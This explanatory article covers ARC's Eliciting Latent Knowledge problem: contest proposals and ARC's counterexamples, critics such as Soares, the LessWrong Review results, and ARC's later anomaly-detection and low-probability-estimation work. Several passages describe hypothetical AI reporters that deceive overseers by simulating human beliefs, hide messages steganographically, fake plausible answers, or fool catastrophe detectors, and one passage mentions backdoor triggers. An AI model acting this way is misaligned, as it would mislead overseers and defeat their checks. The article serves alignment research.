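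Other proposals would penalise a reporter if its internals helped another model predict what people believe. A human simulator's internals should help with this because they contain a description of how people think. One entrant's version, "mind-blindness", trains a detector to look for traces of human simulation in the reporter and trains the reporter to make the detector fail. ARC's counterexample is a human simulator with scrambled workings that no other model can reuse. As an extreme case, ARC cited indistinguishability obfuscation, a cryptographic way of rewriting a program so that it still works but outsiders can learn almost nothing from its code.

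In the comments on the LessWrong copy of the Alignment Research Center post, one reader objected that such scrambling would take far too much computation, citing an estimate of 10²⁷ years to obfuscate a circuit that multiplies two 2-bit numbers. An ARC researcher replied that obfuscation, if it is possible at all, should only multiply the computation a program needs by a constant, which a large enough gap between *h* and *d* would cover. The reader accepted that this was enough under the contest's rules, but still expected the scrambling to fail in practice, because the parts of a neural network must use each other's internal values and another network could probably learn to use them too. The ARC researcher agreed, but said that the proposals also needed unscrambling a reporter to be simpler than getting from a direct translator to a human simulator.

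### A reporter that is useful to another AI

Many entrants proposed rewarding a reporter for answers that help a second AI with some task, since random answers would not help. Usually the task was to guess the predictor's internal state. In other versions the second AI had to predict later footage, tamper with sensors or defend them. Krakovna, Varma and Kumar won a prize for a design in which the predictor itself has to rely on the reporter's output. A human simulator would pass on less of the predictor's information about the world than a direct translator would, so the predictor's forecasts would be worse in situations that people do not understand.

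A reporter can cheat here by steganography, hiding a message inside an innocent-looking one. "The diamond is in the room" and "the room contains the diamond" mean the same to a person, but the choice between them can carry one bit of information to the second AI. The reporter can hide even more in its answers to questions that people cannot answer. Suppose there are 100 such questions, all independent, and the true answer to each is "yes" with 90% probability. The true answers carry about 0.47 bits each, or 47 bits in total, while an arbitrary code that uses "yes" and "no" equally often can carry 100 bits, so the code helps the second AI more than the truth does. ARC thought channels like these were essentially always available, so it gave only honourable mentions to proposals that they defeated.

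The prize-winning versions tried to stop the reporter from hiding messages in its answers. Some removed any information in the phrasing, or used only questions with a few possible answers. Some also required the answers to be consistent with each other, so that the reporter could not make up each one separately. ARC's counterexample was a reporter that hides its message in its choice of a whole coherent world that fits the footage, for example by varying what is happening on the far side of the moon. An entrant can rule out questions that irrelevant, but if tampering is possible, the footage also leaves a lot open about the room, including whether anyone has tampered with the camera. ARC did not know whether a reporter could feasibly compute such a code. It could only imagine cases where this was possible, so it counted the counterexample as a substantial new assumption.

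In *ELK sub note taking in internal rollouts*, one entrant agreed that hidden information was the biggest flaw in this kind of proposal. Two LessWrong commenters suggested much the same fix, passing the answers through several separately trained models. They reasoned that each model would have its own code, so the hidden messages would get lost. One conceded that the models would probably come to share a code eventually. Another commenter, who had won $10,000 for a proposal in this family, was not sure that the method was very promising in practice.

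### A continuous reporter

Sam Marks's proposal was the only winning entry in its family. It uses the fact that a person's beliefs can change abruptly when the world has hardly changed. In ARC's example, a robber steals the diamond and raises a screen in front of the camera that shows a film of the room with the diamond still in it. Over a series of attempts, the robber halves the time taken to raise the screen, from 1 second to 0.5, then 0.25, and so on. The tenth attempt is the first fast enough to fit entirely between two frames of the video.

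| Attempt | Time to raise the screen | Visible on camera? | Direct translator: "Is the diamond in the room?" | Human simulator: "Is the diamond in the room?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 second | Yes | No | No |
| 2 | 0.5 seconds | Yes | No | No |
| 3 | 0.25 seconds | Yes | No | No |
| 9 | 1/256 second | Yes | No | No |
| 10 | 1/512 second | No | No | Yes |

The ninth and tenth attempts differ by 1/512 of a second, about two milliseconds. The penalty is the change in the reporter's answer divided by the change in the predictor's internal state, |*r*(*z*) − *r*(*z′*)| / |*z* − *z′*|, where *z* and *z′* are the states in two similar situations and *r* is the answer, with 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". If, for simplicity, the state is the time it takes to raise the screen, the direct translator's answer does not change between the ninth and tenth attempts, so its penalty is 0. The human simulator's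 answer changes by 1 over 1/512 of a second, so its penalty is 512, and training would select the direct translator.

The penalty can only measure changes in the predictor's internal state, which may not correspond to changes in the world. ARC's counterexample is a predictor that describes the world in sentences. In one situation its state might be "The camera shows the diamond. The diamond is on the pedestal." In another, the second sentence might be "The diamond is not on the pedestal." If distance is the number of words that differ, the two states are 1 apart. The direct translator has to change its answer from "yes" to "no", so its penalty is 1. The human simulator answers "yes" both times because the footage is the same, so its penalty is 0. The penalty therefore favors the dishonest reporter, although it favored the honest one in the first example, and a heavier penalty makes this worse.

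A builder might respond by training the predictor to describe the world more continuously, for instance so that a small change in its internal state always makes a small change to the footage or to what happens next. ARC was not sure that such a description always exists. The world itself can also change abruptly. If a ball barely makes it over a ridge, for example, a small difference in its momentum can make a large difference to its position a few seconds later. ARC had looked for a definition under which the direct translator would always be the more continuous of the two, but neither it nor the entrants had found one.

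### Limits on what the reporter reads

Six winning entries built on the report's penalty for relying on late parts of the predictor's computation, and found other ways to exploit the human simulator's reliance on the footage. Some let the reporter choose which of the predictor's internal values to read, but penalised it for each one. Others trained a "reconstructor" to predict the footage from whatever the reporter had read, and penalised the reporter if the reconstructor succeeded. But in some situations, working out what people will believe takes fewer values than working out what is true, so the reporter does better by being dishonest. ARC said this counterexample had the same structure as the one in the report, so it was unclear whether it counted as new. Most of the proposals had other components that took a more complicated counterexample to defeat.

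The designers could instead fix in advance which values the reporter may read for each question. In the Game of Life, reading one patch of the grid might be enough to answer a question about it. But a predictor might store its knowledge as a list of facts, in the order it derived them. The diamond's location could be fourth on the list in one case and four-thousandth in another, so no fixed set of positions would be enough.

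A different approach gives each of many reporters a random selection of the predictor's values, in the hope that some selections allow direct translation but not human simulation. Invented figures can illustrate ARC's counterexample. Suppose each value has an even chance of being selected, a direct translator needs 20 particular values, and a human simulator can work from any one of 1,000 separate sets of five. About one selection in a million (2²⁰) contains all 20 values. Each set of five has a 1 in 32 chance of being selected in full, so the chance that none of the 1,000 is selected in full is (31/32)¹⁰⁰⁰, less than one in a trillion. Almost every selection that allows direct translation therefore allows human simulation too.

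Two winning entries, one by Adam Jermyn and Nicholas Schiefer and the other by the anonymous entrant P, added another model to compress the predictor's state before the reporter sees it. The compressed version has to contain enough to answer a large set of questions, but not enough to reconstruct the footage. This would make it hard for the reporter to infer what a person looking at the footage would believe. ARC objected that the compressor could do the human simulation itself. It could infer which situations a person would consider possible, group those situations by their answers to the questions, and store only the group. This would take less space than anything that helped with direct translation, since it discards everything that means nothing to people.

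The simplest way to do this is to go through every possible world, which may be far too much work. Shortcuts exist in some settings, but it was a further pessimistic assumption that one is always available. ARC conceded that compression "really does seem to make a bad reporter's job harder", and it expected the best compressor in practice to translate directly in some places and do something more like human simulation in others.

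### Interventions, sequences and a borrowed mind

Abram Demski's winning proposal tests a reporter by changing the predictor's state and seeing whether the results make sense. A person poses a counterfactual, such as "What if the diamond had not been in the room?", by picking a question and an alternative answer. The training procedure finds the smallest change to the predictor's state that makes the reporter give that answer, then reruns the parts of the predictor that depend on what changed. The person asks more questions and judges whether the new answers are plausible together. If the reporter is a direct translator, the change should alter the predictor's model of the diamond, and the consequences should follow from that.

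ARC described a reporter that passes this test by monitoring one small part of the predictor, called the "signal". As long as the signal looks normal, the reporter simulates a human. If something has altered the signal, the reporter treats the change as a coded instruction, such as "pretend the diamond is gone", and simulates a human following it, which produces plausible but made-up answers. Altering the signal is a much smaller change than removing the diamond from a detailed model of the room, so the training procedure always selects it.

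Three winning entries proposed training a series of reporters for a series of predictors, each slightly more powerful than the last. They would penalize the difference between one reporter and the next rather than a reporter's total complexity. In the Game of Life example, which uses invented figures, a human simulator needs 3,000 bits and a direct translator needs 500 + 5*n* bits for patterns of *n* cells. At 100 cells the direct translator needs only 1,000 bits, so training starts with an honest reporter. Each further 100 cells adds 500 bits to it, while switching to a human simulator would take 3,000. After 99 such steps the reporter is still honest, at 50,500 bits. A penalty on total length would have selected the human simulator. ARC compared this to a common view among machine learning researchers that a system trained to be honest early on will stay honest, because staying honest takes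 only small updates.

The counterexample is a predictor that develops a second way of modelling the world. It might first model the Game of Life as objects drifting across the grid, then begin to track individual cells as well. At first the new method might contribute only 1% to its forecasts, so the predictor has hardly changed. But the direct translator needs a new dictionary for cells, which would require around 50,000 extra bits at once in this example. It would be simpler to add a 3,000-bit human simulator for that part of the predictor. ARC expected the resulting reporter to be honest about some things and not others, depending on how the predictor stored them. One commenter suggested having each reporter translate into the terms of the previous predictor, with only the first translating into human terms, but recognised that a sudden jump between predictors could still defeat this.

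ARC also described a proposal that makes honesty useful to the predictor. Partway through a forecast, the predictor describes the situation in human terms to another AI that reasons as people do, but perhaps much better. It then uses that AI's conclusions to finish the forecast. A human simulator would get no help from this, because it would already have done the human reasoning. But the predictor could describe an imaginary room containing a computer that is running a calculation the predictor needs, and say that everything depends on the result. The other AI would then work on that calculation, and its picture of the room would have almost nothing to do with the real one.

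### Sensors, simulations and better judges

Other proposals mostly tried to improve the evidence available to people. Some trained the reporter on the judgements of increasingly careful people, hoping it would extrapolate to the truth. ARC worried that it would instead learn to imitate a judge somewhat more careful than any in the training data, and that some kinds of tampering would still fool such a judge. Others wanted to train in simulations, where the designers know where the diamond is. But realistic simulations are very hard to build, and a reporter could be honest in every simulation but dishonest in the real world. Rewarding a reporter for being useful to people, rather than to another AI, turned out to favour the human simulator. Its answers assume that the world works as people expect, so people who predict the footage using their own understanding do better with those answers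 than with true ones.

Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals*, from the end of December 2021, had already covered extra sensors and experiments. If people keep some sensors secret from the AI, a human simulator can guess where they are and predict their readings too. If they ask another AI for an experiment that would expose tampering, the experiment might tamper with something and produce convincing evidence of a problem that was not there before.

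One possible repair is to treat a situation as suspicious only if a short series of actions can reveal something wrong, on the theory that exposing existing tampering is quicker than tampering from scratch. ARC replied with a hypothetical case in which tampering for 10*N* + 100 steps takes *N* steps to expose. Tampering for 200 steps then takes 10 steps to expose, as the builder would hope, but tampering for 3,100 steps takes 300, which is longer than a simple new attempt of 200 steps. The most thoroughly tampered room would therefore look safer than an untouched one.

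### Convergence and judging

ARC was surprised by the number and quality of the entries, and said several contained perspectives, tricks or counterexamples that were new to it. But most entries explored approaches ARC had also considered, and it had "underestimated how much convergence there would be". ARC had opened the contest believing it had explored only a small fraction of the possible strategies.

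The winning proposals converged too. The list of winners has 29 entries for individuals or teams, including two for Holden Karnofsky, and 16 of the 29 are in the family of proposals that make the reporter useful to another AI. The count is approximate, because an ARC researcher said in the comments that the list was inconsistent about people who had won in more than one family. The number of prizes overstates how many separate obstacles the entrants overcame, because ARC could answer most of those 16 entries with the same new assumption about hidden messages.

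One explanation is that there are few good ideas to find. In support, ARC noted that an earlier paper by Taylor and others discusses an intuition similar to the one behind the continuity proposal, so at least one family did not originate with the report. But all the entrants had started from the report, which described the diamond, the two reporters and a set of penalties to improve on. Several families clearly extend those penalties. Many entrants had also discussed their ideas with each other in Berkeley.

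The contest rules also encouraged similar proposals. ARC had steered entrants towards penalties on a model's internal structure, and advised them not to worry about predictors that had learned anything more complicated than reasoning with a fixed model of the world. It also paid for ideas it already had, so entrants had little reason to look for unusual ones. And because ARC sorted the entries by what defeated them, proposals with different designs could end up in the same family. The shared starting point and the rules could probably have produced most of this convergence even if many other ideas were possible. To test whether they were, someone would have to give the problem to people who had not read the report.

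The judging was also imperfect, as ARC admitted. It had "no doubt made plenty of mistakes" and did not have time to correct them. In the comments on the Alignment Research Center post, one prize-winner argued that ARC had misunderstood another of their entries, which had received an honourable mention. The entry trains a model to work backwards from a question *Q* and its answer *A* to the predictor's internal state *z*. To answer a new question, it asks which answer best explains the state, using Bayes' rule:

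*P*(*A* | *Q*, *z*) ∝ *P*(*A* | *Q*) × *P*(*z* | *Q*, *A*)

If "yes" and "no" are equally likely beforehand, and the state is 1,000 times as probable given "no", the probability of "no" is 1,000/1,001, or 99.9%. The entrant argued that hidden codes would not help, because training scores the model on how accurately it reproduces the real distribution of states. The simplest way to do that would be to map the answer "diamond" directly to the predictor's representation of a diamond. A human simulator would have to do extra work to account for the other situations in which a person might say "diamond".

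The ARC researcher who replied at first described a different method, having mistakenly looked at the entrant's second submission instead of the fifth. They then agreed that the fifth seemed more promising than the versions that hidden codes could defeat. They also sketched a possible counterexample, in which the model assumes that the person's answer is right until it has generated some tampering, and then drops the assumption. They said that this was not yet a formal description and that the proposal was somewhat harder to defeat than the related one in the report. The entrant posted a rebuttal and later retracted it, and the exchange left it unclear whether the proposal deserved a prize. An entry would not have received this second look if its author had not defended it in public.

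No entry met the worst-case standard, but any of these methods might still work on real systems, so the results don't settle how solvable ELK is. For compression and hidden messages, ARC was not sure that the bad reporter could do the necessary computation. One commenter thought the worst-case standard was a mistake because it "locks out the most promising directions". The commenter argued that training data never fully determines what a model learns, so a solution has to rely on some structure in the model, which a method that must work for every possible model cannot do.

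Mark Xu disagreed when asked for an overall view of ELK, writing that ARC still thought it was making rapid progress after about nine months on the problem. It had mostly ruled out a "simple trick" but had not found anything like a core obstruction. He put the chance of a complete worst-case solution at perhaps one in three. Christiano's 50% estimate in December was for whether such a solution exists, so the two figures may not be comparable. Xu said ARC would probably keep going until someone showed that its basic intuitions about the problem were wrong, or until it had worked for a long time "without any tangible progress".

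## Praise, criticism and the vote on the best posts of 2021

### Two popular accounts

Many people learned about ELK from summaries, because the report was long and dense. Marius Hobbhahn, who later co-founded the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, wrote a detailed summary in 2022, prompted by a contest for explanations of AI safety research. He thought some people were shying away from a 50-page report whose main idea took less than two minutes to explain. His summary, less than a fifth as long, went through the report's strategies and counterexamples in order, then did the same for the main families of contest entries.

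Hobbhahn compared the human simulator to the advisers around a political leader. A leader wants accurate advice but may promote people for saying agreeable things and so end up with advisers who have learned to predict the leader's opinions. Nobody can tell these advisers from honest ones as long as the leader's opinions are correct.

He told readers that ELK felt to him like the most promising attempt at alignment, and that whatever came next would not immediately break it. He also warned that he was not confident he had understood imitative generalization, and at least one reader got stuck at the same passage. He left out most of the material on Bayes nets as unnecessary for following the argument. That made the summary easier to read, but the Bayes nets make many of the counterexamples precise, so someone who read only the summary could not really check them.

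Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, explained the problem to a more general audience in *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* on 25 July 2022. He starts with language models. If asked what happens when you break a mirror, a weak model might answer that the mirror is broken, while a more advanced one might answer that you get seven years of bad luck, because that is how such texts usually continue. The advanced model would probably also answer that this is a superstition if asked directly. Training it on corrected answers might make it truthful, or might only teach it to give the answers its trainers believe.

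Alexander described the reporter as a second "head" on the same network. A chess network can have one head rewarded when White wins and another rewarded when Black wins, and both can use everything the network has learned about chess. To explain the penalty on reporters that work with many predictors, he asked readers to imagine a translator of Chinese whom they suspect of making things up. If they play a recording in Japanese, an honest translator will be lost, but a fake one will carry on as smoothly as before.

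Alexander mostly reported other people's views on the problem's prospects and gave no odds of his own. He quoted the authors' view that ELK was among the most exciting open problems in alignment theory, and said that none of their dozen or so strategies was entirely satisfactory. He warned that many of ARC's objections would seem "speculative or nitpicky or bizarre", and gave ARC's reasons for raising them anyway. The post ends with a long quotation from a critic, followed by Mark Xu's one-in-three estimate from April.

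### "ELK shaving"

Two months earlier, a LessWrong user had dismissed the whole project as "ELK shaving", a pun on "yak shaving", which means doing a series of small preliminary jobs before the real one. The user began by quoting Yudkowsky, who had written that Christiano's "incredibly complicated schemes" had no chance of working before the AI company DeepMind destroyed the world.

The user complained that a hundred pages of causal diagrams let people feel they were making progress and have very sophisticated discussions without facing the main danger, which is that a sufficiently smart AI can do whatever it wants, however clever the constraints. The user also asked how trusting the AI's answer to a question differs from trusting the AI not to deceive you in general, and hoped to be wrong about all this.

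The report partly answers that question. The reporter is an extra model, trained separately, and its training never rewards it for a successful theft. It might learn to repeat what people already believe, which is a narrower failure than plotting against them. But nobody knew how to train a reporter to avoid even this failure, so the user was right that people could not yet trust its answers.

One commenter thought ELK was far more general than the report made it seem. In their view, the causal diagrams only made the idea concrete, and much of the report's length came from listing simple strategies and explaining why they fail. They also saw ELK as an attempt to get past the limits of amplification and debate, and thought it put an upper bound on how much interpretability could achieve even in theory.

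The criticism that the format encouraged discussion more than progress is harder to dismiss. An entrant could win $20,000 by forcing ARC to make one new assumption, whether or not the idea led to further progress. Karnofsky and West had both said their own entries did little to solve the problem.

### Soares and the sharp left turn

Nate Soares, the critic whom Alexander quoted, ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an alignment organisation that Yudkowsky co-founded. On 12 July, Soares (2022) reviewed a series of research plans in *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* and argued that most did not address the hardest part of the problem, which he called the "sharp left turn". This is the point at which an AI's abilities start to work far outside the situations it was trained on, but the properties that made it safe do not carry over.

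The post consists of dialogues with imaginary versions of other researchers. An imaginary Ryan Greenblatt, another alignment researcher, presents the plan in place of Christiano, who was on holiday when Soares last tried to understand ELK. Under this plan, the designers train a reporter alongside an AI as it becomes more capable, and the reporter alerts them as soon as the AI starts to consider deception. A third system uses this information to bring out the bad behaviour so that gradient descent can remove it. The imaginary Greenblatt says the plan requires only that a process able to create an intelligence can also create a decoder for it.

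Soares answered that the AI's most important gains might not come from gradient descent. Humanity's technological knowledge grew suddenly as it accumulated in culture, with little help from genes. If an AI improves in a similar way, the designers may have no easy or quick way to correct it through training.

The AI's concepts might also change too fast for the reporter to keep up. Soares imagined researchers scanning the brains of mammals throughout their evolution. By decoding the visual cortex, they can follow what an animal sees, and this keeps working up to the primates. Then one species invents language and abstract mathematics, and the scanner is of little use for following its thoughts about topology.

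Soares thought the designers would be no better off if the reporter did keep up. A reporter that could understand an alien mind would probably have to be very capable itself, and the designers would have to keep it honest through its own sharp left turn. He concluded that the plan was "assuming its way out from under the hard problem". He also admitted that he was probably misunderstanding the plans he discussed and turning some of them into stupider versions.

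Christiano replied at length in the comments. He listed four ways an AI could gain abilities other than through gradient descent:

- It might search internally for hypotheses or strategies that work well.
- Patterns of thought inside it might compete, with the most powerful ones taking over.
- It might reason about how to think better.
- It might build new algorithms that have alignment problems of their own.

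He thought some of these were real problems, but did not think any was fatal. He saw aligning a search inside the AI as very similar to aligning gradient descent on the outside. In his view, if the designers had succeeded up to that point, the AI would want to stay aligned as it changed how it thought, and would be working on the problem too. He admitted that competition between patterns of thought could be trickier, because the AI has less control over it.

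Christiano replied to the second objection that ARC wanted to update the reporter along with the predictor, rather than have another AI try to decode the predictor from outside. ARC usually thought about a single step of gradient descent, and asked how to find a good reporter after the step given a good one before it. He read Soares as either saying that ELK might be unsolvable or repeating the first objection. He asked for an example of what the AI might be computing, with an explanation of why that computation would stay accurate in unfamiliar situations and why the reporter would not. When he went through such cases himself, he did not see any big dealbreakers.

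In another comment, someone at ARC objected to Soares's account of what ELK was for. The commenter said ARC wanted answers to a narrow set of questions that would be enough to judge the consequences of an action. It did not plan to ask an AI whether it was being deceptive, since the AI might not know. The commenter placed this work roughly in outer alignment, the problem of giving an AI the right goal in training. The sharp left turn sounded to them more like inner alignment, the problem of making sure the trained AI pursues that goal.

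John Wentworth, whose research Soares had praised for at least attacking the right problem, criticised Christiano's method of working only on concrete difficulties. He thought that finding a faithful concrete version of the problem might be the hard part, in which case the method would automatically fail. It would also tend to produce plans that ignore dangers nobody has thought of yet. Christiano replied with an analogy from cryptography. Suppose a cryptographer works on a better way to distribute keys, to stop an attacker from sitting between two people and impersonating each to the other. This would not solve security as a whole, but it would be odd to criticise the work on the grounds that the real difficulty is unknown attacks. Christiano was willing to believe in a deeper obstacle if it summed up a pattern of failures. But he thought existing alignment strategies failed for more basic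 reasons, so there was no such pattern for the sharp left turn to explain.

About two months later, Soares returned to the subject with notes on Greenblatt's actual plan. He suggested that both sides might accept a conditional claim that Christiano's family of plans offers little hope under certain pessimistic assumptions. One of those assumptions was that early AIs can gain a lot of ability without further gradient descent. As Soares understood it, Greenblatt tentatively accepted this and Christiano did not. A commenter, apparently Greenblatt, agreed only that this specific plan would be much less likely to work, and still called work on parts of it a good bet.

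Soares's first objection concerned predictors that do their own learning or planning, a case the ELK report had left open. Christiano's list showed that ARC had since thought about such predictors, but he had reasons for hope but no method for handling them. Soares never described a specific AI on which the reporter would fail, although under ARC's rules one such description would have been enough to defeat a proposal. He doubted that anyone could solve ELK for a very capable AI but, unlike some other critics, did not try to prove it impossible.

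### Objections to the worst-case standard

Some of ARC's sympathisers also questioned its worst-case standard. Akash Wasil, who had entered the contest and found it valuable, thought it more natural to rank proposals by how much they reduce the chance of misalignment. As an invented example, if ordinary training had a 50% chance of producing an honest reporter, one new method might raise this to 52% and another to 95%, with each failing in one far-fetched case. Both would count as failures in the builder-breaker game, but the difference between them would matter greatly to anyone about to switch on a powerful AI.

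Wasil wanted ARC to publish estimates of this kind and to say what it would do if it expected human-level AI in two years and still had no solution. The report's appendix on practical advice covers some of this by recommending a combination of several imperfect methods. Wasil did not find the report's argument for focusing on the worst case compelling.

Another objection to the worst-case standard is that people decide what kind of AI to build. The standard requires a method to work however strangely the AI thinks. In late 2021, MIRI announced a project to encourage AI that thinks more like a person, which would make problems like ELK easier. A commenter on the ELK report explained that MIRI was quite sceptical that the worst case could be solved, so it was trying to make the easier cases more likely. If this works, designers can avoid the worst mismatches between the AI's concepts and people's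 instead of having to translate between them.

Christiano's defence was mainly about how to do research. He thought people should not become too pessimistic about an approach until they saw fairly concretely where it got stuck, and that studying one very specific failure was the main way to eventually make progress. The report had also argued that a worst-case solution would help most if AI advanced quickly or people failed to coordinate, because they would "no longer have to rely on hope". These are good reasons to look for a worst-case solution, but they are less helpful for choosing between imperfect methods if nobody finds one.

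According to Wasil, many people were also unsure how ELK fitted into a larger plan. They asked whether solving it would solve alignment, how anyone would get a superintelligent predictor that had not already overpowered humanity, and whether the reporter would need to be superintelligent too. Christiano answered some of this in comments after the report came out, explaining that ARC hoped to train AI systems to propose actions that people like. If the people judging those actions knew everything the AI knew, this would be the same as ordinary training with human feedback. When they did not, ELK would give them the missing facts first. Wasil thought the debate with Soares would have been faster and better if the report had explained more of this.

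### Fourth place in the Review

The ELK report came fourth in LessWrong's Review of 2021 posts, which finished in early 2023. *Voting Results for the 2021 Review* lists it as number 3 because the numbering starts at 0. The three posts above it were Xu's essay on strong evidence, Anna Salamon's on reputation and public relations, and Yudkowsky's on naming a price you would be cheerful about. The report was therefore the highest-placed post about AI among the 149 that had received the required review.

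The report won $600, as did seven other posts in the second tier of prizes. Its three authors seem to have split the money equally, because *Prizes for the 2021 Review* lists Cotra's total winnings as $200 and she won nothing for any other post.

The published results list each vote separately, with only 22 for the ELK report. Eight voters gave it the maximum score of 9, five gave it a 4, and nine gave it between −1 and 1. The eight votes of 9 make up about three quarters of its net total, before any extra weight for experienced users. Xu's winning essay has more than 40 votes, only four of them at the maximum. If the list is complete, about nine in ten of the 238 voters did not vote on the ELK report, and its high place came from a small group who thought it extremely important.

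Its place in the Review was much higher than its joint 51st by karma. Posts with nearly the same karma ended up all over the list:

| Post from 2021 | Karma | Place in the Review |
|---|---|---|
| *ARC's first technical report* (the ELK report) | 228 | 4th |
| *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* | 228 | 8th |
| *Whole Brain Emulation: No Progress on C. elegans After 10 Years* | 224 | 46th |
| *What Do GDP Growth Curves Really Mean?* | 222 | 61st |
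| *Gravity Turn* | 220 | 111th |
| *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization* | 216 | Not on the final ballot |

The comparison is rough, because these karma totals include votes cast after the Review and some high-karma posts never reached the ballot. But karma was clearly a poor guide to what voters would value a year later. The ELK report did much better in the Review, where each voter had a limited number of points, than it did in karma.

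*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* could easily have missed the final ballot. Its first reviewer wrote mainly because nobody else had reviewed it, and called it "way too important to get dropped out of the Review". The reviewer had seen few technical posts get as much engagement from the alignment community, and thought it was a model of how to present a problem so that more people work on it. But the reviewer had found the first few pages hard to read and given up after them, and so was judging the report's importance largely by how other people had responded to it. The reviewer recommended Christiano's *My research methodology*, which voters ranked 27th, as substantially more useful.

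Wasil's review focused on how ELK had helped him and other newcomers in Berkeley. He had benefited most from seeing the builder-breaker method in use, and he thought the report taught people why alignment is hard by making them work out for themselves why a training strategy might produce a dishonest reporter. He said it also created a common language and a "shared culture" that helped him meet collaborators and spend more time on alignment. He granted that this culture may also have reduced independent thinking and spread several misunderstandings.

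The third reviewer left out the technical questions, having written about them elsewhere. The reviewer considered the report one of the most important posts of 2021 for the growth of the AI safety community, although much of the related work happened in 2022. The reviewer found it well explained and said that it connected toy examples to philosophical problems and got many people to concentrate on the same thing at once. The reviewer thought readers might not appreciate how old the problem was, but gave the authors full credit for the "excellent packaging". As far as the reviewer knew, ELK was still an open problem, and one benefit of the attention was that people had learned how quickly this kind of research moves.

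## What ARC worked on after the contest

When LessWrong's voters ranked the ELK report in early 2023, ARC had mostly stopped comparing ways to train a reporter. In late 2022 it published a paper, *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence*, and a post by Christiano explaining how the paper's subject bears on ELK. Both grew out of the approach in the report that had most excited ARC, which was to ask why a reporter's answers are consistent. In ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, Christiano wrote that the organization had shifted over the past year to "focusing almost entirely" on this approach.

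### Explaining the normal case

The new plan starts from situations in which the diamond appears on camera because it really is there. In the predictor's forecasts for these situations, millions of pixels form a diamond, several cameras show it consistently from different angles, and it stays the same over time. The designers look for an explanation of how the predictor's workings produce this very specific pattern. When the predictor forecasts a picture of the diamond in a new situation, they test whether the same explanation applies.

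Suppose the normal explanation is that light reflects off a stable arrangement of atoms. If a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames of video, the picture stays the same, but only because the robber copied the diamond's appearance. The normal explanation fails, so the designers reject the plan without having to label a theft correctly or imagine how one might work.

Christiano did not expect anyone to prove why a complex predictor behaves as it does. The paper looks for a weaker kind of argument, one that starts by assuming quantities are unrelated and revises the estimate when someone points out a connection. Mathematicians reason like this when they predict, without a proof, that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by two. Filan (2023), introducing an interview with Mark Xu, described the hope that formalizing such reasoning would make it possible to define a "mechanistic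 anomaly" mathematically.

At this stage ARC had reduced ELK to the problems of defining an explanation, finding explanations automatically, and using them to detect anomalies. Christiano thought there was a good chance that finding explanations automatically would prove impossible, by this plan or any other. He said that if this was the only obstacle left, ARC would at least have turned ELK into a purely algorithmic problem. The reduction also narrowed the ELK report's goal from a reporter that could answer any straightforward question to an anomaly detector that only indicates whether one pattern has its usual cause.

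Christiano recommended a similar change of target to people who wanted to run experiments. He argued that existing models offered hard anomaly detection problems but no hard instances of ELK, so the anomaly detection problems were likely to be "better research targets than a direct attack on ELK". In one such problem, researchers train a network to misbehave only when its input contains a hidden trigger, called a backdoor, and then test whether a method detects that the misbehaviour has a different cause. The Alignment Research Center later published a theoretical paper on backdoors, and other groups tested anomaly detection themselves. In *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025), a visitor similarly found that ELK made sense as philosophy but was hard to translate into concrete experiments on current models.

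Nine months after the contest closed, the problem's best-known author was advising experimenters against working on it. Some of the later decline in direct work may reflect people taking his advice.

### When the AI has an unusual reason

The designers can't be sure that their training cases contain no tampering. Christiano suggested choosing a threshold, *ε*, larger than the share of training cases that might involve tampering. Any set of reasons that accounts for at least 1 − *ε* of the training cases could be the full set of good reasons. If any of these sets fails to explain a new case, the designers treat the case as suspicious. In the simplest version, where each case has a single reason, they reject every case whose reason accounts for *ε* or less of the training cases.

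The table uses invented shares and an *ε* of 1%.

| Why the diamond appears on camera | Share if robberies are common in training | Verdict | Share if robberies are rare in training | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody tries to steal it | 80% | Accept | 99.3% | Accept |
| The vault stops a robber | 19.5% | Accept | 0.2% | Reject |
| Someone has tampered with the camera | 0.5% | Reject | 0.5% | Reject |

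If robberies are rare in training, the detector is as likely to flag a clever defence as a theft. Christiano acknowledged this problem at length. A commenter on the Alignment Forum copy of the post thought that the typical important case would be like this, with people wanting an AI to do things for unusual reasons. This is true of the SmartVault, whose owner needs an AI because the vault's defences are too complicated to operate by hand.

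To fix this, Christiano proposed adding another sensor, such as a pressure plate under the diamond. If the diamond is safe, its presence causes both readings, whether the vault stopped a robber or nobody came. If a robber fakes both readings, they don't depend on the diamond. The detector could therefore look for the earliest point where the causes of the two readings meet. He thought this was plausible, but had mostly put it aside until ARC knew more about what explanations would look like.

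The post had a much narrower audience than the ELK report. Christiano warned at the top that it was not meant to be understandable to many people, and it has 67 points by the Alignment Forum's count.

### From anomalies to estimates

In its 2024 overview, *A bird's eye view of ARC's research*, ARC presented its recent papers as parts of one programme on explanations. The open questions included how to measure an explanation's quality, how to prevent cherry-picking, and whether every behaviour has an explanation. ARC believes that it does, and calls this belief the "no-coincidence principle". Under this principle, if a computation does something that would seem very unlikely based on simple reasoning, there is a structural reason for it.

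By then ARC had another use for explanations, estimating how often a model produces a very rare output. Hilton's talk *Low probability estimation* described tests in which methods using a model's internals beat naive sampling. David Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher, later wrote three posts on obstacles in the agenda, covering the search for explanations, anomaly detection and low-probability estimation. Hilton (2025), in *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda*, recommended them to readers who wanted to understand the objections.

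In 2025, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) made estimation its main goal, a different problem from ELK that it hoped would serve the same purpose. *Competing with sampling*, published that November, describes a "catastrophe detector" that inspects a model's outputs, and a training process that searches for inputs likely to set it off and trains the model to behave better on them. There are two main difficulties. A model smarter than the detector could fool it, and catastrophes might be too rare to turn up in random tests. The post deals almost entirely with rare catastrophes and leaves the problem of a fooled detector for later. That problem is the one that resembles ELK, because the output looks fine to whoever checks it but the model may know that it isn't.

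Its example is a catastrophe that happens only if three conditions hold at once, each with a probability of one in a million. If the conditions are independent, the probability of all three is (10⁻⁶)³ = 10⁻¹⁸. Random testing would need about 10¹⁸ runs to estimate this. Someone who understood the structure could estimate each condition separately with about a million runs, three million in total, and multiply the results. But the conditions may not be independent. If they always occur together, the true probability is one in a million and the estimate is a trillion times too low. A good explanation has to reveal any such connection.

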